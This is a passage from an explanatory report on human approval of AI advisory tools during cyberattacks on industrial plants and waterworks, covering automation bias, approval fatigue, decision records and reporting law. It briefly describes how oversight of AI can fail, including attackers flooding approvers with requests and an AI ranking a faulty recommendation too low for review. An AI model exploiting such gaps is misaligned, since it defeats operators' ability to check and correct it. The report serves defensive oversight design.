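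Other cities kept their water flowing throughout. Plymouth lost communication with two water towers and several wastewater pumping stations, and crews ran them by hand. South St. Paul and Maple Plain lost some automated controls and switched to prepared procedures. Maple Plain also declared a local emergency, which its mayor ended two days later after consulting staff, utility operators and the responding agencies, according to the City of Maple Plain (2026). Playbooks often omit who may end a response, even when they name who starts it.

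Service did suffer elsewhere. CBS News' *America's water systems are getting hacked amid security gaps* reports that water pressure fell in Clayton County, Georgia, and the authority told customers to boil their water, though service returned within hours. The FBI and EPA wrote that the damage depended partly on what each controller did and on whether the utility could switch to manual operation.

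### Norsk Hydro, Colonial Pipeline and Arkansas City

Staff face a different decision with ransomware, which locks an organisation's files until it pays, because the attack often starts in the office network and they don't know how far it has spread.

Norsk Hydro, a Norwegian aluminium producer, discovered such an attack in the early hours of 19 March 2019. The company isolated its plants from the infected network, refused to pay, and rebuilt its systems from backups. Its smelters kept running with more manual work, while some of the plants that shape the metal slowed down or stopped. Stopping a smelter is dangerous because the metal in the cells can freeze solid after a few hours without power, so it was safer to keep the smelters running by hand, even with most office systems gone.

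Colonial Pipeline, which carries fuel to the eastern United States, made the opposite choice on 7 May 2021. Joseph Blount, its chief executive, told a Senate committee that an employee found a ransom note on an office system shortly before five in the morning. A control-room supervisor ordered the shutdown to keep the malware from reaching the control network, and staff stopped the whole pipeline in about 15 minutes. Investigators later found no evidence that the malware had reached that network.

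TechRepublic's *Industrial Systems Under Siege* says that the attack shut the pipeline down for six days, which led to fuel shortages and a state of emergency affecting 17 states, although it was the company that shut the pipeline down, as a precaution. The decision was defensible given what the supervisor knew at dawn, and a pipeline, unlike a smelter, can stop safely. But better evidence that the two networks were separate might have allowed a smaller step or an earlier restart.

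In September 2024, ransomware hit the water plant in Arkansas City, Kansas, a city with one IT employee. The screens that staff used to monitor the plant went black. The city closed every active connection, took the plant off the internet and ran it by hand, and customers kept their water. High Plains Public Radio's *Kansas lawmakers hear about efforts to secure utilities* (2026) reports costs of $60,000 for forensic and legal advice and $105,000 for infrastructure, plus overtime. Closing the connections ended the intruders' access, but it could not take back what they had seen during the three or four days before anyone noticed them.

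None of these accounts describes an AI tool advising the people who made the decisions. The accounts support the approval sequence only indirectly, by showing that the useful facts were mostly about the physical process: what was still running, what was in storage, and whether people could operate the equipment by hand.

### How long a plant can run by hand

The IT Nerd, a blog, reports that only 15% of organisations could manage more than 48 hours of manual operation. It takes the figure from *The Missing Pillar of AI Security*, a report of 17 November 2026 by an industry group, the OT Cyber Coalition, which cites a SANS Institute survey. The blog doesn't give the survey's year or number of respondents. SANS (2026) scheduled a presentation of its latest survey for 10 November, a week before the coalition's report, so that survey may be the source. The figure is best treated as a second-hand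 estimate until someone matches it to the survey's own question.

The wording also matters because respondents said whether they could "fully sustain" manual operations beyond 48 hours. Some of the other 85% might be able to run part of a plant for a week, or all of it for a day and a half. An earlier SANS Institute survey, from 2023, found that 56% had a documented and exercised plan for reduced or manual operation during a cyber incident. Both results can be true, since a plan that works for an afternoon may fail on the third night because there are too few staff.

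For example, suppose the invented waterworks needs one person for dosing and the intake, one for the filters, one for the main pumps and one at each of the two remote stations. Braham needed only a couple of hours, but staffing these five posts for 48 hours would take 240 hours of work, or 20 twelve-hour shifts. Ten people could cover that with two shifts each, in addition to the staff investigating the attack.

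Repairs often take two days or more. *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025) reports on a SANS Institute survey of 330 professionals, 22% of whom said their organisation had suffered an incident in the past year. The published categories add up to 56% of incidents taking at least two days to repair after containment, and about a fifth taking more than a month. These percentages are based on roughly 70 organisations, and only 40% of the incidents disrupted operations. A plant also doesn't necessarily run by hand throughout a repair. Even so, a plant that plans for one night of manual operation has prepared only for the shorter repairs.

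Practice is the easiest way to find out how prepared a particular plant is. Christopher found that organisations that included frontline technicians in their exercises were nearly 1.7 times as likely to report strong readiness, although they were rating themselves. The waterworks could run its dosing by hand for a full shift on a quiet day, record how far chlorine drifts from the set point, and ask the operator how many more hours they could have continued.

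## Keeping human approval a real check

At the waterworks, the AI tool misread a harmless write and recommended stopping the dosing pump. The shift supervisor refused because the stock tank reading and two hand tests contradicted the tool. After a year of sound recommendations, the same supervisor might approve the next one in five seconds without asking for a tank reading or a hand test. The log would show a name and a time in both cases, so it can't show whether anyone checked.

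### Five ways approval fails

Automation bias is the tendency to rely on a machine without enough checking. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem the tool did not mention. Stopping the pump over that harmless write would have been an error of commission. The works came close to an error of omission in August, when the tool left the dosing PLC off its list of affected controllers. An approver is unlikely to catch an omission because there is no request to review.

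Alarm fatigue develops when people see so many alarms or requests that they stop examining each one. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for the point at which AI agents produce work faster than people can review it, and warns that this can happen unnoticed long before anything breaks.

Loss of manual skill affects approval as well as repairs. An operator who has not dosed by hand for two years may accept a doubtful automatic plan because refusing it would mean running the pump alone.

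Time pressure limits which readings an approver can get. It may also make people more likely to follow wrong advice, but this is less certain. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a paper on AI advice to pathologists, found that earlier studies disagreed and suggested that the effect depends on the task.

An approver may also be unable to see the evidence. For example, a supervisor woken at home by a call saying "the system has confirmed an attack" can judge only how confident the caller sounds.

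### Where these ideas come from

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the basic problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), a paper mainly about industrial process control. She argued that automating routine work leaves operators with the hardest part, taking over when the automation fails, while depriving them of the practice they need to do it. They also have to spend most of their time monitoring, which people do poorly. She based this argument on existing research rather than an experiment.

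Endsley and Kiris (1995) tested part of this argument by having participants make navigation decisions with help from an expert system, a program that applies stored rules, and then making the system fail. People who had relied on more automation understood the situation less well and took longer to decide after the failure. Endsley and Kiris concluded that this was most likely because people had been passively receiving answers instead of working them out themselves.

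Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed studies from aviation, medicine and the military. According to *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026), they attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people divide limited attention. A busy operator looks at whatever the automation is not handling. They also found automation bias in experts and teams, and concluded that training and instructions do not prevent it. Telling approvers to stay alert is therefore a weak safeguard.

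### Security analysts with AI advice

The most direct recent test is Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*. In this trial, 167 professional security analysts each sorted 25 reported emails into malicious and harmless. One group of 56 saw an AI agent's verdict and a short explanation, while a control group of 52 worked without AI. (The rest received the emails in the AI's order but did not see its verdicts.)

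The agent had made no mistakes on these emails, so Bono inserted some. Each analyst's queue contained one harmless email labelled malicious and one malicious email labelled harmless, each with an explanation that fitted the email. The table shows how often analysts gave the wrong answer.

| AI verdict | Wrong with AI | Wrong without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly "malicious" | 12% | 18% |
| Correctly "not malicious" | 14% | 35% |
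| Wrongly "malicious" | 54% | 48% |
| Wrongly "not malicious" | 46% | 17% |

At these rates, analysts with AI got about 21 of the 25 emails right, compared with 17 for those without it. But they were nearly three times as likely to miss an attack that the AI had called harmless. A plant that measured only average accuracy would see a clear improvement and miss the new weakness. The difference for emails wrongly called malicious was too small to distinguish from chance. Analysts with AI spent longer on the malicious emails, and Bono concludes that they did not accept the agent's alarms without checking them.

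Microsoft ran the trial on its own product, and each analyst saw only two inserted errors. Bono recommends letting the agent close the emails it classifies as harmless, since analysts mostly agree with those verdicts. That may be sensible for a large volume of email, but for controllers it would remove a check that still caught 54% of the false all-clears in the trial. A person could instead review a random sample of all the all-clears.

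*It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) studied real work in a university's security centre, where six experienced analysts chose to use an AI assistant on 108 alerts. They reused some or all of its text in 91% of their reports but kept its verdict in only 67% and its recommended action in 69%, so they were willing to disagree with it. One analyst caught an invented internet domain by asking the assistant where the domain had come from.

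In all seven outright conflicts, the AI had called an alert malicious and the analyst called it benign. No analyst changed a benign verdict to malicious, perhaps because the AI's benign verdicts were all right, or because the analysts made the same kind of error as Bono's. Nobody independently checked the assistant's accuracy, so the study cannot show which explanation is correct.

For 26 of the alerts, analysts also deleted the AI's stated uncertainty before filing the report. They often had good reason, because they knew what was normal on their network. But an approver who reads only the finished report would see a firmer conclusion than the AI's.

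### When explanations help

An explanation can make a wrong answer more persuasive. According to *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026), people may treat the presence of an explanation as a sign of competence instead of judging its content. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the AI's answer is easier than solving the problem alone.

*Human-Centered Explainability in AI-Enhanced UI Security Interfaces* (Rajhans, 2026) compared four types of explanation by having 12 security analysts and 12 graduate students each judge 16 simulated alerts. They were right 65% of the time with only a confidence display, 71% with a short written rationale, 78% when the screen showed what would change the AI's verdict, and 82% with both a confidence display and a rationale they could open. Novices sometimes accepted the written rationales uncritically.

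Rajhans works for the security vendor Palo Alto Networks. Every participant received some kind of explanation, so the study can't show whether explanations are better than none. It also doesn't report how often people accepted wrong advice.

For a plant, the most useful explanation is probably one that points to a reading someone can check. If the explanation is "The set point is now 3.0, so the stock tank should be falling at 10 litres an hour", the operator can check the tank. A paragraph about the attacker's likely motives is less useful because the approver can't check it against a reading.

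### What carries over to plants

Some evidence suggests that professionals resist wrong advice better than the public. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), a study of identification tasks, West Point cadets followed wrong AI advice on easy items about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the general public. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found that automation bias was much weaker, or absent, when experts did tasks from their own work. Many of the studies that found the bias used paid online volunteers with little reason to check carefully. But Bono's participants were professionals doing a familiar task, and nearly half still missed the false all-clear.

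There is less evidence from control rooms. For *Managing the unexpected* (2025), Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues recruited 92 people, mostly chemical engineering students, to run a simulated formaldehyde plant. One group had AI support that detected faults early and suggested steps. In the two simpler scenarios, this group reacted and recovered faster than a similar group without AI. In the hardest scenario, which had a flood of alarms, the AI made no significant difference to their results. Filtering out less important alarms reduced errors in that scenario, although operators' adjustments became less accurate.

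The faults in that experiment were equipment failures, not attacks, and the published comparisons do not measure how participants responded to wrong advice. No published study appears to measure how often plant operators or control engineers accept wrong AI-produced threat intelligence. The trade publication IIoT World reports a warning from Nicole Carignan of the security vendor Darktrace that industrial security teams suffer from both automation bias and excessive distrust, but gives no rates.

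Plant managers can reasonably assume that staff will check less after a machine's all-clear and that visible evidence will help, but they shouldn't use the 46% or the 8% as estimates for their own plant. Plant staff have an advantage over email analysts because they can often test a claim against the physical process. But they face real attacks much less often, so they get less practice at recognising one.

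### Trust should match reliability

Trust here means how far people rely on the AI, and it is well calibrated when that reliance matches the AI's measured reliability. Reliability has to be measured separately for each kind of recommendation. Suppose the waterworks finds that its tool correctly identified the affected controller in 46 of 50 cases, but correctly recognised a chlorine overdose in only 2 of 10. The supervisor can accept a controller match after a short check, but should require a hand test before accepting an overdose finding.

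Trusting the tool too much means accepting both claims after the same quick look. *Trusting the Tool* notes that false alarms often lead people to neglect a useful tool. Here, that would mean ignoring the good matches because the overdose alarms were so often wrong, and the plant would lose warnings it pays for. How far to rely on the tool also depends on how serious a mistake would be, as in the earlier break-even calculation.

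CISA and ASD's ACSC list increased trust among the benefits of involving operators in AI decisions, and involvement probably does increase it. In the study by Banstola and colleagues, use of the assistant rose from 1.4% of alerts in the first four weeks to 47.9% in the last four, after the researchers added screenshots of the sources and revised the report layout. They say the assistant's substantive work stayed the same when they added the screenshots. Reports based on instructions that analysts had written themselves also kept more of the AI's text.

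The screenshots made checking easier, so some of the extra trust may have been justified. But *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) found that a redesigned display helped people find an AI agent's errors faster and raised their confidence with no meaningful effect on accuracy. More trust is useful only if the system is reliable enough to justify it. If a trial shows that the tool is often wrong, a successful effort to involve operators should lower their trust in it.

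Surveys of trust can't show which has happened. Rajhans reports a "trust calibration" score, but the questionnaire behind it measures how much people trust automation. Measuring calibration would require comparing how much people relied on the AI with how often it was right.

### Remedies and what they cost

| Remedy | What it protects against | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Approver judges before seeing the AI's advice | Adopting the AI's answer as a starting point | A minute or more per request, and people dislike it |
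| Second person confirms high-consequence steps | One person's mistake or fatigue | Another skilled person at two in the morning, and some delay |
| Limit on requests | Approval by habit | Some events get no individual review |
| Regular manual operation | Skill loss | Staff time and a less steady process |
| Wrong recommendations inserted in exercises | Unnoticed decline in checking | Preparation, and resentment if it feels like a trap |

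The supervisor first sees the process readings and log entries with the AI's recommendation hidden. The supervisor records a decision, such as "stop" or "wait", then reveals the recommendation and explains any change of mind. *Trusting the Tool* reports that committing to a judgment in this way reduces over-reliance. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* cites an experiment in which people handled wrong AI advice best under the conditions they liked and trusted least, so complaints about the extra step do not show that it has failed. The works would use this step only for control-system changes.

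A second approver helps only if their errors are independent of the first approver's. If two people each miss 30% of wrong recommendations independently, both miss 0.3 × 0.3 = 9%. If the second sees the first signature and agrees out of courtesy, the figure stays close to 30%. The second approver should see the evidence before learning the first approver's decision. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) also recommends that nobody who benefits from an approval should oversee it, which at the waterworks would rule out the manager who bought the tool.

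Manual practice should include analysts as well as operators. One analyst in Banstola and colleagues' study said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion." That may only mean the tool is good. But *The Psychology of Learning from Machines* (2026) describes a study in which students who had practised with generative AI scored 17% worse in exams without it than students who had never used it. AI use may erode the skills of experienced staff more slowly than it hinders students' learning. Having analysts assess one threat report a week without AI would give the works some evidence of whether they are losing skills.

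### How many requests fit in a shift

Suppose an AI tool sends the shift supervisor 120 approval requests in one shift, and each takes four minutes to check properly:

120 × 4 = 480 minutes = 8 hours

The requests fill the whole shift, leaving no time for a break or for running the plant. If the supervisor can spare one hour for approvals, the limit is 15 requests. A daily limit isn't enough, though, because 15 requests in ten minutes would leave only 40 seconds for each.

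*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft favours sending people only the higher-impact or uncertain actions, and that Anthropic and Perplexity have identified approval fatigue as a weakness. With fewer requests, reviewers can give each one more attention, but someone has to decide which ones matter. If the AI ranks its own requests, it can rank a faulty recommendation too low for anyone to review. The control engineer should therefore define in advance which categories of action need approval, and a person should review a sample of the rest.

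Any request over the limit follows the playbook's rules for unanswered requests. A sudden flood of requests also deserves investigation. The Singapore Consensus cites work in which Google DeepMind researchers expect attackers to cause approval fatigue deliberately. An intruder could trigger dozens of harmless requests to tire the supervisor before the one the intruder wants approved.

### Inserting errors to test the approvers

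Inserted errors show whether approvers can still recognise bad advice. The plant should run these tests on a training system, where nobody can carry out the wrong step on live equipment. Bono's method is a useful model. He took real cases, changed the verdict and borrowed an explanation from a similar case. The waterworks could take an old request and change one fact, such as naming the intake PLC instead of the dosing PLC or using a tank level from six hours earlier.

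Suppose the works inserts 20 errors over several exercises and the approvers catch 14, or 70%. With so few tests, luck has a large effect on the score. A standard calculation, the Wilson interval, gives a 95% range of about 48% to 85% for the true rate, so a manager still can't be sure that approvers catch at least half of wrong recommendations. If the approvers caught 70 out of 100, the range would narrow to about 60% to 78%.

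The exercises also need correct recommendations, because someone who refuses everything would catch every error. Suppose two approvers each see 20 wrong and 60 correct recommendations. Both refuse 14 of the wrong ones, but one refuses six of the correct ones and the other refuses 42. The second approver refuses 70% of both the wrong and the correct recommendations, and so can't tell good advice from bad.

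Pooling the results across staff gives a larger sample but can hide one approver who catches almost nothing. Approvers will also probably check more carefully during an announced exercise than at the end of a night shift, so the score is likely to overstate how well they usually perform. The works should tell staff that it inserts errors and use the results to improve training and screens. If it punishes people for low scores, they may learn to refuse everything.

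### Results that should change the AI's authority

The works should set its thresholds before it sees the results. The ones below are invented examples.

| Measure | Reduce the AI's authority if | Consider more if |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations caught in exercises | Approvers catch fewer than 14 of 20 | They catch at least 19 of 20 and accept most correct ones |
| AI accuracy, for each kind of step | It falls below the level the plant relied on when it allowed the step | It stays above that level for a year, including storms and start-ups |
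| Missed problems in a sample of all-clears | The sample contains a serious one | A large sample contains none |
| Acceptance rate through the shift | It rises late at night while the requests stay similar | It stays steady under a normal workload |
| Time spent and evidence opened | Approvals arrive faster than anyone could read the request | Approvers look at the readings that matter |
| Manual operation | Staff cannot hold the process within limits for a full shift | They can, without the AI |

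One bad result can justify a reduction, but an increase should require good results on every row and apply only to the kind of step tested. Even if someone checks a sample of 60 all-clears and finds no missed problem, the true miss rate could still be as high as about 5%.

Activity logs can reveal a poor check more reliably than they can prove that a check was good. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent. They readily found mistakes that caused a visible failure. When a faulty program passed the automatic tests, they often missed the defect but remained highly confident, and some ran generic checks that could not have revealed it. Similarly, an approver may open every file without ever looking at the tank level.

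If approvers score poorly in exercises, the works should first find out whether they lacked evidence, time or skill. A poor score does not by itself justify removing the approver and letting the AI act. Until the works has fixed the cause, it can go back to using the tool to supply facts without recommending steps.

### Green's objection to human oversight

Human approval can also make a bad tool look acceptable. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policies and argued that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies expect. He wrote that the policies therefore legitimise faulty algorithms, create a false sense of security and let vendors and agencies avoid responsibility. He was writing about government decisions, but a vendor could also defend an unreliable industrial tool by pointing out that a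 person approves every step.

A small calculation supports his concern. If a tool is wrong in 30 of 100 recommendations and the approver catches 70% of the errors, nine wrong steps go ahead. If a better tool is wrong in five and a weaker approver catches only half, two or three go ahead, so in this example the stronger approver does not make up for the worse tool.

The studies of experts doing familiar work suggest that oversight can be better than Green feared. Even when given misleading advice, Bono's analysts caught some attacks that the agent alone would have missed. Plant staff can also test many recommendations against the physical process before acting, which is harder to do with a prediction about, for instance, whether someone will commit a crime.

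These replies justify keeping a well-designed check but not relying on an untested one. A partial check can still do net harm if it leads a plant to adopt a tool it would otherwise have rejected. Green instead proposes institutional oversight, in which an agency must first justify using the algorithm and show evidence that the proposed human oversight works, then submit that case to public review. A plant can apply the first part by measuring the tool's accuracy and how often its approvers catch errors before the tool goes into use. Public review is harder, because attackers would also learn from the results which false recommendations the staff are likely to accept.

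## Who answers for the decision

The person named in an approval log may not have chosen the AI tool, the number of staff on shift or the time allowed for a decision, yet after an accident many people will hold only that person responsible. Responsibility involves three questions: who had authority to approve the action, who must explain it afterwards, and who is liable, meaning who may have to pay compensation or face a penalty.

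### Authority, explanation and liability

The authority to make a decision, the duty to explain it and the liability for any losses often fall to different people. On the October night when the waterworks stopped its dosing pump, the shift supervisor had the authority to stop it. Management had to explain the stop to the regulator and the town. If the contractor had been careless with the stolen password, the contractor might owe the waterworks money despite having no say in the decision.

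The table shows the usual pattern, though contracts and national law can change any entry in the last column.

| Who | Authority | What they must explain | Possible liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management | Chooses the tool, the staffing and the limits on the AI | The incident as a whole, to regulators and the public | Fines and claims against the company; sometimes personal penalties |
| Approver | Permits or refuses listed steps | The reason for each decision | The employer usually pays for ordinary mistakes; serious carelessness can lead to dismissal or prosecution |
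| Control engineer | Sets process conditions and advises on changes | The technical advice | As for the approver |
| AI supplier | None over the plant, but decides how the model changes | Model versions, known faults and the supplier's own logs | Breach of contract, or harm from a defective product |
| Outside security provider | Only what the contract delegates, such as closing a listed connection | Its alerts and actions | Breach of contract or negligence |

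The AI tool has no row in the table because it cannot pay a fine or answer a regulator's questions. Osborne Clarke's *Regulatory Outlook*, a law firm's summary of official guidance on AI agents, notes that a human remains accountable for what an agent does. CISA and ASD's ACSC likewise hold humans responsible for functional safety, and want clear roles for developers, data owners and users to avoid confusion after an incident.

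### A record that lets someone rebuild the decision

An investigator needs to know what people knew at the time, which is easy to confuse with what they learned later. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend logging an AI system's inputs and outputs with timestamps. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre wants every agent action to be attributable to a particular system or user, according to CIR Magazine's *NCSC*. Those logs cover what the AI did, but the investigator also needs a record of what the approver did and the readings from the process.

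The completed record below is from the waterworks' second alert, when the AI tool misinterpreted a harmless write and the supervisor refused to stop the pump. The times and version numbers are invented.

| Entry | Completed record |
|---|---|
| Source documents | Gateway log showing a write at 22:10; asset list; saved copy of the August advisory; work orders for the dosing PLC (none open) |
| Model version | Supplier's model, release 4.2; the works' own instructions, version 17 |
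| Prompt and output | Both saved in full. Output at 22:12: "Set point probably raised to 3.0 mg/L. Stop the dosing pump at once." |
| AI identity | Account "ai-advisor-01", read-only, which no person uses |
| What the approver saw | Saved screens: readings and log entry at 22:31, with the AI's recommendation hidden until 22:33 |
| Decision and reason | 22:32, "Wait." 22:35, stop refused: "Stock tank down 1.7 litres, not 3.3. Two hand tests at 1.0. Treated-water tank at 55%, too low for a stop." |
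| Action | Pump left running; contractor's access kept closed; engineer asked to compare the PLC's program with the approved copy |
| Process response | Hand tests of 1.0 mg/L at 23:00 and midnight; stock tank falling 5 litres an hour; program matched at 23:10 |
| Added at 23:20 | The write reset the pump's running-hours counter; the work order was under the intake PLC |

The last row has its own timestamp so that nobody mistakes it for something the supervisor knew at 22:35. The supervisor's decision was sound, but the record shows that the tool searched only the dosing PLC's work orders. The works should fix how it files work orders or widen the tool's search.

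Saving the output matters because nobody can reliably recreate it. An LLM may answer the same prompt differently the next day, and a supplier may retire the version that produced the answer. Web pages change too, so the works saves the copy that the tool read. CISA's April warning about PLCs, for example, changed in July.

Software can fill in most of these entries. The supervisor only has to add the decision and a one-sentence explanation, which is about as much as anyone can write during an incident. A refusal needs a record as much as an approval does, because the attack may turn out to be real.

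### Reporting duties and their status

Several laws require plants or their suppliers to report incidents, but two of the best known were not yet in force, according to the latest accounts, from late 2026. All of the guidance from CISA and ASD's ACSC is voluntary.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadlines | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU NIS2 Directive | Mostly medium and large operators in listed sectors, including energy and water | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, final report a month after that notice | Binding through national law |
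| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Manufacturers of products with digital elements | Early warning in 24 hours, fuller notice in 72, then a final report | Reporting binding since 11 September 2026 |
| US grid standard CIP-008 | Operators of higher-impact power-grid systems | One hour after deciding that an incident is reportable; end of the next day for an attempt | Binding |
| US CIRCIA | Critical infrastructure companies that the final rule will define | 72 hours for an incident, 24 for a ransom payment | Not in effect |
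| UK NIS Regulations 2018 | Operators of essential services | 72 hours | Binding |
| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | The same operators, plus new groups | 24 hours, then a full report in 72 | Not yet law |

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but its duties begin only when CISA's final rule takes effect. MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reports that CISA sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October and that the review was still open on 11 November. National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026) gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. Until then, reporting to CISA is voluntary for most private plants, though they may have separate duties to other regulators.

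The House of Commons passed the British bill on 16 June 2026, and Lords committee sittings followed on 1 and 3 September, according to UK Parliament's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2025) page. Mondaq's *Cyber Security And Resilience Bill* places it at the Lords' report stage, where members can still amend it. On 12 October, the government said it would explore strengthening the bill against AI-related risks and look at how operators could report near misses, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Monthly Wrap-up (UK, EMEA And The US)* (2026). Such a reporting scheme could cover near misses like the refused stop at the waterworks.

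Under NIS2, an incident is significant if it causes, or could cause, severe disruption or financial loss to the operator, or considerable damage to other people. The October attack would probably qualify, since someone altered the chlorine dose and the works stopped treating water. If the operator became aware of it at 02:23, when the engineer found the altered program, the early warning would be due within 24 hours and the fuller notice within 72. The early warning has to state whether the operator suspects a malicious act, but it does not have to name the attacker, so the operator can leave out an uncertain AI attribution.

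When software raises the first alert, it may be unclear when CIRCIA's 72-hour reporting period begins. The period would run from the moment a company reasonably believes that an incident has occurred. An unchecked AI alert probably doesn't give a company that reasonable belief if most such alerts are false, but a company that leaves an alert unread over a weekend may struggle to defend the delay. The decision record helps because it shows when someone checked the alert and what they concluded.

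Companies may have to keep records for years. Infosecurity Magazine's *US* (2026) reports that CISA's draft rule would make companies keep material about a reported incident for two years. The EU's AI Act will generally require users of high-risk AI systems to keep the systems' logs for at least six months. A plant subject to both rules would have to keep its records for the longer period. The records also name employees, so privacy law may limit who can read them.

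### Duties before anything goes wrong

Article 20 of NIS2 also requires an operator's management body to approve the company's measures for managing cyber risk, oversee how staff carry them out, and take training. National law must make it possible to hold the body's members liable for the company's breaches of the risk-management rules. Managers can delegate the decision to stop a pump to the supervisor, but they still have to answer for that arrangement. Because NIS2 is a directive, each country's law sets the exact duties and penalties.

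US rules differ by sector. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC) writes binding security standards for the bulk power system, meaning large generators and the transmission grid. CIP-008 requires operators of higher-impact systems to test their incident response plan at least every 15 months and to document any departure from it during a reportable incident. CIP-010 requires them to authorise and document changes to a recorded baseline that includes firmware, software, open network ports and security patches. They must also test changes to the most critical systems before making them, except in defined emergencies.

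These standards allow AI advice, but a company still has to show who authorised a firmware change. An ordinary set-point change falls outside the CIP-010 baseline, so a plant can follow the standard and still have no good record of why someone altered a setting, unless it also keeps a decision record.

The NERC standards do not apply to water systems. America's Water Infrastructure Act of 2018 requires drinking-water systems that serve more than 3,300 people to assess their risks, including cyber risks, and prepare an emergency response plan. Attackers reached Braham, but with about 1,700 residents it is probably too small for the requirement to apply.

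### When the AI Act covers a threat-intelligence tool

The AI Act's heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems. Annex III, its list of high-risk uses, includes AI intended as a safety component in managing road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. As adopted in 2024, the act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people or property.

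Recital 55, part of the act's explanatory introduction, gives a water-pressure monitor as an example of a safety component and states that components intended solely for cybersecurity should not qualify. A tool that reads threat reports, matches them to the asset list and recommends closing a contractor's access therefore appears to fall outside the high-risk class. But recitals are not binding by themselves. *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that courts and authorities use them to interpret the articles, which are binding.

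A tool could become high-risk if its purpose changes. Suppose the supplier adds a function that predicts dangerous chlorine levels from any cause and stops the pump. The tool would then protect people's health as well as the network, so its purpose would no longer be solely cybersecurity. The works could also make an advisory tool high-risk by connecting it to the pump for the same purpose. Under Article 25, whoever changes a system's intended purpose in a way that makes it high-risk takes on a provider's duties, which are much heavier than a user's.

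A tool that stops the pump only when it detects an attack is harder to classify. Its purpose is cybersecurity, which suggests the exclusion applies, but a wrong stop could endanger the town, which fits the definition of a safety component. The European Commission has published draft guidelines on classification, according to Paul Weiss (2026). Until a final version or a court settles the question, a plant with such a tool would be prudent to treat it as high-risk. Factories need a separate check because Annex III's infrastructure entry does not cover ordinary manufacturing, but an AI safety component built into a regulated product may still qualify as high-risk under a different provision.

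The AI Act's high-risk duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force on 27 July 2026 (Cooley, 2026). It postponed the duties from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for those embedded in products (Leaseurope, 2026). Plants should check definitions against the amended act; Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks each change.

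Once the duties apply, Article 14 will require providers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand their limits, disregard or reverse their output, and stop them. It also mentions automation bias. Article 26 will require the organisation using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. A plant could adopt both articles now as a standard for its approvers, even if its tool is never classified as high-risk.

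### What supplier contracts have to settle

The Cyber Resilience Act generally excludes stand-alone cloud services unless they contribute to a product's main function, as Penningtons Manches Cooper's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026) explains. Many LLM tools are cloud services, so a plant may hear about a serious flaw only if its contract requires the supplier to report it. Even for covered products, the act's full security requirements do not apply until 11 December 2027, according to HSF Kramer's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2026).

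A contract for the waterworks' tool should at least require the supplier to:

- announce model changes in advance and identify the version behind each output
- disclose any sign that the AI can give improper advice, as CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend
- preserve its logs after an incident and hand them over
- report a security incident within 12 hours, so that the works can meet a 24-hour deadline

The contract with an outside security provider needs to list which connections the provider may close, whom it must call and who may reopen each connection. Mondaq's *Data And Cyber School* (2026) reports that the British bill would regulate some managed service providers directly and let regulators designate critical suppliers. The operator would still have its own duties.

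Liability caps are easy to overlook, but they can leave the works with most of a loss even if the supplier accepts all the blame. If the supplier limits its liability to one year's fees, $60,000, and its faulty recommendation leads to a wrongful stop that costs $400,000, the works bears $340,000. The price of the tool should reflect this risk.

Injured residents may have a separate claim. A new EU directive on product liability treats software, including AI, as a product and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Under the directive, someone injured by a defective tool could claim against its manufacturer without proving carelessness. The directive does not cover the works' lost business, so whether the works can recover that loss still depends on the contract.

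### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argued that when an automated system fails, the nearest human operator can absorb the blame despite having had little control. This protects the system's reputation and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The control-room light showed only that the system had sent the valve a signal to close, but the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed. They then cut back the emergency cooling water. Public accounts put much of the blame on the operators, although the official inquiry also criticised their training, their procedures and the design of the control room. The waterworks'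 operator avoided a similar mistake by not relying on the altered PLC's signal that the pump had stopped.

Elish's argument rests on a few well-known accidents, so it cannot show how often people unfairly take the blame. The person nearest the failure may also be partly at fault. In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the safety driver had been looking at her phone, and that Uber had supervised its drivers poorly and done too little about their tendency to stop paying attention. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable and charged only the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

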